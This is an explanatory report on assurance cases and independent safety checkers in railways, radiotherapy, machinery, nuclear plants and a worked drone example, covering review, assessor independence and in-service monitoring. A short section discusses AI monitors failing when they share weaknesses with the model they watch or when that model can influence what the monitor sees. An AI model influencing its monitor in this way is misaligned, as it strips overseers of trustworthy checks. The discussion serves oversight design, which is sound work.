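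For railways, the European Union also requires an independent assessment body to examine how a company has managed the risks of a significant change to the railway. For train protection, the body's most useful questions are probably about braking assumptions and the accuracy of the track data, because the driving software and the protection system may both rely on that data.

### A second calculation before radiotherapy

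A radiotherapy machine directs radiation at a tumour from several angles while its metal leaves shape the beam. Planning software calculates how long each part of the treatment should last and what dose the patient will receive. An error in these calculations can injure the patient or leave the tumour undertreated, so hospitals use a second program to recalculate the dose before treatment.

Regulators approve the planning software as a medical device, but the rules for this check come largely from professional guidance. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends independent verification of the calculated dose. Its task groups have published separate advice for simple treatments and for those that vary the beam's intensity. A hospital should test its second program before using it, and decide in advance how large a disagreement must be before staff investigate. The second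 program should be separate from the planning software, preferably with its own data files and a different calculation method.

A second, separate program can still repeat the first one's mistake, because both need measurements that describe the machine's beam. When a hospital in Springfield, Missouri, set up a new system in 2004, a physicist measured small beams with a detector that was too large for them. Before anyone found the error in 2009, 76 patients had received overdoses of about 50%. A different program using the same measurements would also have calculated the wrong dose.

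*Independent Recalculation Outperforms Traditional Measurement-Based IMRT QA Methods in Detecting Unacceptable Plans* (Kry et al., 2019) compared hospitals' own checks of radiotherapy plans with an outside test. A US quality assurance centre sends hospitals a model of a head and neck that contains radiation detectors. Each hospital plans a treatment for the model, irradiates it and returns it, and the centre compares the measured dose with the planned one. Hospitals also report the result of their own check, which usually involves delivering the plan to a measuring device before treatment.

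The researchers examined 339 of these tests. They recalculated each hospital's plan with a separate program and asked which check had identified the plans that failed. With common pass marks, the recalculation flagged 12 times as large a share of the failures as the hospitals' own measurements did. Neither check was good at finding smaller errors.

The researchers calculated doses using standard descriptions of each type of machine that the centre had prepared, rather than each hospital's own beam data, so their check could reveal a mistake in the hospital's data. A hospital that loads its own data into both programs removes some of this independence. The study does not show how well the check would then perform, so it does not establish that every second calculation is better than a measurement.

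Recalculation may have done so well because calculation errors contribute to many failed tests. Kerns and colleagues (2017) found substantial errors by the planning software in about two thirds of failed head-and-neck tests. Edward and colleagues (2020) found that calculation errors also contributed to failures with models of the lung and spine. A recalculation can't detect a patient lying in the wrong position or a machine that delivers the plan incorrectly, because the plan itself is right. The hospital needs measurements and checks at the treatment machine to catch those errors.

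Radiotherapy, unlike the drone company, has an outside test of whether its checks find real failures. The American centre supplies the same physical model to many hospitals and measures the result itself. Most sectors test the checker against faults that its developers or owners choose.

### Learned safety components in machinery

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to get an outside assessment for any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A machine with a built-in learned safety system also needs an assessment, but only for that system. The assessor is a notified body, a testing organisation that a government has designated for the purpose. Manufacturers need the assessment even if they follow a published standard.

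Suppose a learned program plans a factory robot's movements, and a conventional laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes near. The scanner and its stopping circuit perform the safety function, so the learned planner doesn't trigger the requirement for outside assessment. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a learned camera system that recognises people and stops the robot, the camera system needs that assessment. The rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep the checker conventional.

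The term "self-evolving" could mean only systems that keep changing in use, or it could also include programs that learn during development and then stay fixed. A manufacturer with a fixed model should ask the notified body early which meaning applies, because a wrong guess could leave it without a required certificate.

The Regulation also sets requirements that resemble a boundary checker's guarantee. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data about its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe.

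None of these requirements measures how often a learned planner and its checker fail together. Machine builders often use ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, to guard against common causes of failure. For designs with two channels, it awards points for measures such as separation, diversity and protection against interference, and requires at least 65 out of 100. Diversity is worth 20, so a design with two identical channels can still pass with 80. This is reasonable for random hardware faults, but it would give little assurance if both channels ran the same learned model.

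The EU's AI Act originally classed an AI safety component as high-risk if product law required an outside assessment of the product. Changes that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers wanted to spare machine makers two parallel assessments, so they intend the AI requirements to fit into the machine's assessment procedure.

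The Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess learned safety components about eighteen months before those duties apply. The notified body will have to do this while detailed standards for AI in safety functions are still incomplete. A manufacturer can reduce this uncertainty by giving the safety function to a conventional checker, if the checker can sense the hazard. A laser scanner, for example, may not be enough for a robot that must tell a hand from the part it is gripping.

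### What exists for AI developers

AI developers do not yet have anything comparable to a nuclear regulator's guide. Illinois SB 315, a law signed in July 2026, requires audits of AI developers. OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", published in September 2026, proposes applying safety cases to the training of the company's most advanced models, but the proposal does not bind anyone else.

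Both could lead to better evidence, but neither yet specifies what makes a checker independent of the model it supervises. A developer would need to know whether the checker and the model are allowed to share a base model, training data or a vendor, and how often they are allowed to fail together. Using an outside auditor settles only who examines the evidence. AI monitors can miss harmful behaviour, particularly when they share weaknesses with the model they watch or when that model can influence what they see.

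Drawing on the nuclear cases, an auditor could start by asking the developer to list every way the supervised model can send information to the monitor or change its settings, as HSE did for the EPR. The auditor could also refuse to accept a combined failure rate until the developer has measured how often the model and the monitor miss the same thing.

### Who has to prove what

| Sector | Who must prove what | What counts as independent |
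|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars under the UN rules | The manufacturer shows that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent, careful human | An independent reviewer of the safety case. The rules set no measure of independence between the primary system and a checker |
| Drones under SORA's enhanced containment rules | The operator shows that no single failure takes the drone beyond its buffer | No one fault can defeat both the flight control and the containment |
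| Air traffic separation | Those who set the separation show that it meets the target without collision avoidance | Nothing, because the checker earns no credit |
| British nuclear plants | The operator shows production excellence and provides independent confidence-building | A team from outside the supplier, and protection that control systems can't disable |
| US nuclear plants | The applicant shows that the plant can cope with a shared software failure, or that the risk is acceptable | A backup that the same software fault is unlikely to disable |
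| European railways | The company shows that train protection meets the safety target without help from the driving software | Separate protection, and an independent assessment body for significant changes |
| Radiotherapy | The hospital's physicists show that a second calculation agrees with the planned dose | A separate program, preferably with a different method and its own data files |
| Machinery in the EU from January 2027 | The manufacturer shows that the machine is safe, with an outside assessment if a self-evolving component performs a safety function | A notified body. The Regulation sets no limit on joint failures |
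| AI developers | Developers covered by the Illinois law undergo audits. OpenAI proposes safety cases for training | Neither specifies this for a checker |

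## Reviewing the case and keeping it valid after approval

A certification authority accepts an assurance case if it finds no major flaws in the reasoning and no major weaknesses in the evidence, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which draws on Kelly's work. Finding these problems can be slow because authors often assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. Reviewers may therefore have to work out the argument from the documents before they can judge it.

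### Reviewing a flawed version of the drone case

Suppose the drone company submits an early version of its case. The top claim is that at most 1 flight in 1,000,000 leaves the permitted area, and three claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner errs on at most 1 flight in 1,000 | Flight records |
| The checker misses at most 1 demand in 1,000 | 2,995 staged demands without a miss |
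| The planner and the checker fail independently | Contracts showing that they come from different suppliers |

The reviewer first compares the top claim with the hazard, a drone injuring someone. This version of the case lacks the separate claim about needless descents, which can also injure people. The reviewer also checks that the top claim names a software version, a site and a set of conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns against applying findings about one AI tool to its developer or to a whole family of models.

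Next, the reviewer traces each claim to its evidence. The contracts are genuine, but they may not support the third claim. Rushby recommends comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure he discusses, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

where E is the evidence and C the claim. It is 0 if the evidence is equally likely either way, and close to 1 if the evidence would be very surprising were the claim false. Suppose that 90% of independent pairs of components come from different suppliers, but so do 70% of pairs with a serious shared weakness. The contracts then score 0.2/1.6, or about 0.13.

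A test with false satellite positions would do much better. If the drone passes it 95% of the time when the checker doesn't rely on satellites and 5% of the time when it does, a pass scores 0.9. That score applies only to this one shared cause. These probabilities are invented, and Rushby doesn't expect assessors to calculate such scores in most cases. The comparison is mainly useful for deciding which evidence to ask for.

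The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the reasoning or the evidence. A test flight on which one fault made both components fail would contradict the independence claim. If both suppliers bought the same satellite receiver, the contracts would still be accurate, but independence would no longer follow from them. If the checker's supplier had subcontracted the work to the planner's supplier, the contracts would be misleading.

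Most practitioners seem to know this technique. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 of the 19 people interviewed had used such challenges, and one thought the best source of confidence was a big open discussion between the case's authors and several reviewers. Reviewers can also use the seven broad categories of defeaters in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) as a checklist, but the taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments, so it probably has gaps.

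A challenge is easily lost once the meeting ends. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each one, based on a survey of 46 papers. A card for the shared receiver might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the defeater, and how did it come to light? | Both suppliers use the same satellite receiver. The reviewer found this by tracing parts |
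| When? | During the review of version 3, before approval |
| Who raised it? | An assessor with experience of satellite navigation |
| Why does it matter? | One false position could defeat both components |
| Where does it apply? | Everywhere, but especially near tall buildings |
| How did the company respond? | It gave the checker a ground radar. Buildings may still block the radar, so a new site reopens the card |

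Gohar and colleagues also want developers to record which challenges they rejected and why, because a later change may make one of them valid. They tried the cards themselves on two systems and left studies with other users to future work.

Finally, the reviewer asks the company what result would make it withdraw each claim. Too many errors would make it withdraw its claim about the planner's error rate. But the company that submitted the contracts may have no answer for its independence claim, because no flight or test could change who the suppliers are. It should replace that claim with one that a test could disprove, such as "No false satellite position can mislead both components."

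### Who may review

IEC 61508 sets the assessor's minimum independence by integrity level. Level 1 requires an independent person, level 2 an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option applies if the design is new or complex, or if the developers have little experience of similar designs. A large company may use its own assessors as the independent organisation if their management and resources are separate enough from the developers'.

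ISO 26262 has four degrees of assessor independence, from I0 to I3. At grade C, the assessor must come from a different team and have a different direct superior. At grade D, the assessor must be independent of the developers in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may still work in another department of the same company. The drone company gave its checker grade D for illustration, so under ISO 26262 another of its departments could assess the checker. A regulator that applied IEC 61508 at level 3 to a design this new would probably want a separate organisation.

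IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the verifiers had no part in developing the system and form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and can report their findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers can't cut the verifiers' budget. A verifier with only technical independence might find the shared receiver and then lose the funding to investigate it.

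An assessor can also lose independence over time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought an organisation should not provide services to an AI developer and later audit it. An assessor who recommended the ground radar may be reluctant to find fault with it a year later. Song treats having no memory of earlier review rounds as a separate kind of independence, which is easy to arrange for an AI model but harder for a person.

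### When builder and verifier use the same AI model

Ghanem argues that the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 are proxies for whether the builder and the verifier make mistakes in the same places, which the standard does not measure. Two organisations with separate staff, managers and budgets would satisfy the standard even if they licensed the same AI model and shared its blind spots. The evidence that models' errors overlap makes such shared blind spots a serious concern, although Ghanem's claim about them remains a hypothesis.

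Ghanem would therefore measure each pair of builder and verifier with the coincident-failure ratio. People would still decide what the specification should require, be accountable for the result, and stop the system when its own checks may be compromised. However, measurement can't replace the older kinds of independence, because a verifier with a perfect ratio is of little use if the builder's manager can suppress its report.

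Sion and April translate the three kinds of independence into rules for AI agents. The verifier shouldn't see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The builder's software shouldn't start, configure or stop the verifier. The verifier's reward shouldn't depend on the builder's success. They also say that before the builder writes any code, a person should approve a list of what the verifier must demonstrate, so the builder can't adjust the claims to suit the program.

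Their experiment with planted faults supports the first rule, because the separate verifier found more of the faults than the builder's own tests. The verifier from another provider found fewer than the same-model verifier, but that may be only because it was a weaker tester.

The experiment also shows why reviewers need to check the tools that produce the evidence. In 14 of 15 runs, the verifier's raw evidence would have blocked the release of a correct program. Much of this happened because the researchers' own test software ran some of the verifier's tests incorrectly, and the problem emerged only after a builder model disputed the results. A reviewer who looked only at the verdict would have blamed the program.

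### The Nimrod safety case

A common objection to safety cases is that they are prone to confirmation bias, because the writer sets out to show that the system is safe and so tends to look for evidence that it is. A British government inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, examined what may be the best-known example.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation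 of deviance*.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had not been closed or properly dealt with. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces a passage that blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

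The independent adviser did not prevent any of this. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. An auditor of the flawed drone case could likewise confirm that both supplier contracts were signed and filed without asking where the suppliers buy their receivers.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", making them much shorter, and having the armed services write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement of December 2009. A case written in-house still needs an outside challenge. The drone's pilots and technicians know about things a consultant would miss, but they may also have become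 used to them.

### Do structured cases improve judgement?

Rushby's remedy for confirmation bias is to have several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters, and to keep their challenges and the answers in the case. The Nimrod inquiry supports another reply, that the method was sound but badly applied. It concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible for the Nimrod because the fuel and the hot pipes were so close together. It is hard to test as a general defence, since people can say that any failed case was badly written.

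In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for better evidence and found very little. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Their verdict is somewhat more credible because they work on safety cases themselves. They point out that few cases are public and that no company will pay to assure the same system twice just for a comparison. They propose testing rival explanations of how safety cases change what engineers do, including explanations unfavourable to safety cases.

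The older approach, in which developers follow steps prescribed by guidelines, has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2017 that no accident or serious incident had been traced to a flaw in the development of aircraft software, although faulty requirements had contributed to some. He added that nobody fully understands why the guidelines work, so it is hard to know whether they would work as well for a learned planner.

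Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a case deserves. Graydon and Holloway tested twelve such methods in a 2016 NASA report. Rushby explains that they slightly altered the inventors' examples and got implausible results from every method. He suspects that the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a statement that a case is "92% convincing". The regulator can still reasonably ask for a structured case, because the structure helps a reviewer find the specific points they dispute.

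### Which changes reopen which claims

Under the traditional view, which Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a case shouldn't need frequent updates, and an argument that has to change after the system enters service was invalid from the start. That is too strict for a company that retrains its planner every few months. It needs to know in advance what each change reopens:

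| Change | What the company must show again | What can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | How often it errs, what kinds of demand it creates, and that it doesn't slow or disturb the checker | The proof of the checker's code and the parachute drops |
| New position sensor for the checker | The position error, the warning distance, the shared causes, and the rates of misses and false alarms | The parachute drops and the planner's error rate |
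| Wider operating domain, such as stronger winds | The hazards, the warning distance, both failure rates and the shared causes | The evidence that the power supplies and computers are separate |
| Changed checker code | The proof, the response time, and the staged demands | The parachute drops and the planner's error rate |

Suppliers of checkers often promise that a customer can update the primary system without revisiting the case. This can be true of the checker's own guarantee, if the checker meets the conditions for a guarantee that holds for any primary system. But the case for the drone's one-in-a-million figure has to be revisited after an update, because that figure depends on how often the planner errs and where.

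Suppose the current planner errs on 1,000 of every million flights, and 40 of those errors happen near tall buildings. The checker misses 1 in 50 errors there and 1 in 10,000 elsewhere. The company then retrains the planner. It now errs on only 500 of every million flights, but 100 of those errors happen near tall buildings.

| Planner | Escapes near buildings, per million flights | Escapes elsewhere | Total |
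|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 | 960 × 0.0001 = 0.096 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 100 × 0.02 = 2.0 | 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04 | 2.04 |

The retrained planner makes half as many errors, but more than twice as many drones leave the area. The checker has not changed, and every claim about how it works is still true.

The company can look for this problem by running the new planner in "shadow mode", in which it plans real flights without controlling them. If the planner makes no more than 5 errors in 10,600 flights, the company can be 95% confident that the planner errs on at most 1 flight in 1,000. The fleet flies that many in under six days. But 5 errors are far too few to show what share happen near buildings, so the company also needs many extra shadow flights near buildings.

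An assessor could approve the update procedure once instead of approving every update. The company would agree to limits on the planner's error rate in each kind of place, and promise not to change the planner's connections to the checker. If an update met both conditions, the company would only have to record it. Otherwise, the update would go back to the assessor. The argument can stay the same even though the evidence changes with each update.

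### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous products, requires developers to monitor the case in service with safety performance indicators. As Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers have to treat the claim as false. A claim can still be false even if the measurement hasn't crossed the threshold.

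Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as drones that left the area. Leading indicators give a warning beforehand, and UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging ones alone. The drone company might start with these:

| Indicator | Claim it tests | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands per 1,000 flights | The planner errs on at most 1 flight in 1,000 | More than 1.25 over 30 days | Go back to the previous planner |
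| Checker misses | The checker misses at most 1 demand in 1,000 | Any miss | Ground the fleet and find the cause |
| False alarms | At most 1 flight in 10,000 ends in a needless descent | 12 or more in 30 days | Find the cause and avoid busy roads |
| Assumption violations | The wind is at most 5 m/s, the position error is at most 5 metres, and the parachute opens in time | Any reading beyond a limit | Ground the drones at that site and recalculate the warning distance |

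The thresholds for demands and false alarms allow for chance variation. The fleet makes 60,000 flights in 30 days, so a planner that errs on exactly 1 flight in 1,000 would cause about 60 demands, and more than 75 in only about 1 month in 40. A sharp fall in demands also deserves attention, because the planner may have improved or the checker may have stopped detecting the planner's errors.

Misses are too rare for this kind of statistics. The checker faces about 730 demands a year, so even if it exactly meets its target of 1 miss in 1,000 demands, there is a 52% chance of at least one miss in a year. It would take three misses in a year, with three drones leaving the area, to cast serious doubt on that target. The company should therefore investigate the first miss and look for a cause that made both components fail. It will notice misses only if it keeps using the separate tracking system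 from the tests.

Assumption violations are probably the most valuable of the four, because misses come so late. A gust of 6 m/s on a day when no drone strays does no harm, but it shows that the warning distance is too short. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method of challenging each claim in the case is a good way to find such assumptions. It also shows the assessor why the company chose to monitor these quantities and not others.

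Fleet-wide averages can hide a local problem. If 4% of demands occur near tall buildings, the company expects between 2 and 3 such demands a month. An increase to 7 would raise the monthly total only from 60 to about 65, well below the threshold. Separate estimates for each situation would reveal the increase. When it is uncertain which situation the system was in, Herd and colleagues divide the observation between the possibilities. If there is a 70% chance that a failure happened in rain, it counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather.

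### Using field data in the case

Field data can also correct the failure rates that engineers took from handbooks. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat use the fault tree to calculate how high each important component's failure rate could rise before the system missed its target. They attach that limit to the part of the safety argument that depends on it. If the observed rate exceeds the limit, engineers know which part of the argument to revisit.

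Suppose the radar, the computer and the parachute fail on 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 of every 1,000 demands, and the checker as a whole is allowed to fail on at most 1. The parachute's rate could rise to 0.7 if the others stayed the same, or the radar's to 0.6. But if the parachute's rate rose to 0.6 and the radar's to 0.5, the total would be 1.2, which exceeds the checker's limit even though neither part has reached its own. The company should therefore recalculate the total whenever any rate changes noticeably.

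Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a drone leaves the area and none of the leading indicators has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators is inadequate, and the company has to add indicators as well as repair the drone. They concede that a warning may come too late to act on.

### Reporting incidents and stopping operation

Commercial aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and the regulator can order a correction for every aircraft of the type. European aviation law generally requires organisations to report occurrences covered by its mandatory scheme within 72 hours. For the drone, a useful report would include the planner's version, the positions from satellites and radar, the wind, and when each part of the checker responded.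 It should also name the claim that the incident puts in doubt.

Regulators need not ground a fleet for every fault. Rushby cites a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and the repairs are imperfect. In extreme cases regulators stop operation, as the FAA did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of its batteries. Ratiu and colleagues list restrictions short of stopping operation, namely lower speeds, wider safety margins and a smaller operating area.

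The drone company can keep flying if it understands the fault and a restriction clearly contains it. For example, it can close one site if strong gusts occur only there. It should stop the whole fleet if a drone leaves the area for an unknown reason, if a fault might affect both the planner and the checker, or if the data that would reveal a miss are no longer arriving.

The company should write these rules down before the first flight. People were not alarmed by fuel leaks on the Nimrod in the 1970s and 1980s because they had come to see leaks as normal. Similarly, a manager who has waived a wind limit five times without an accident will find it easy to waive it again. Someone who isn't responsible for deliveries should have the power to ground the drones. Before the drones fly again, the assessor should review the claim that failed and the evidence for the revised version.
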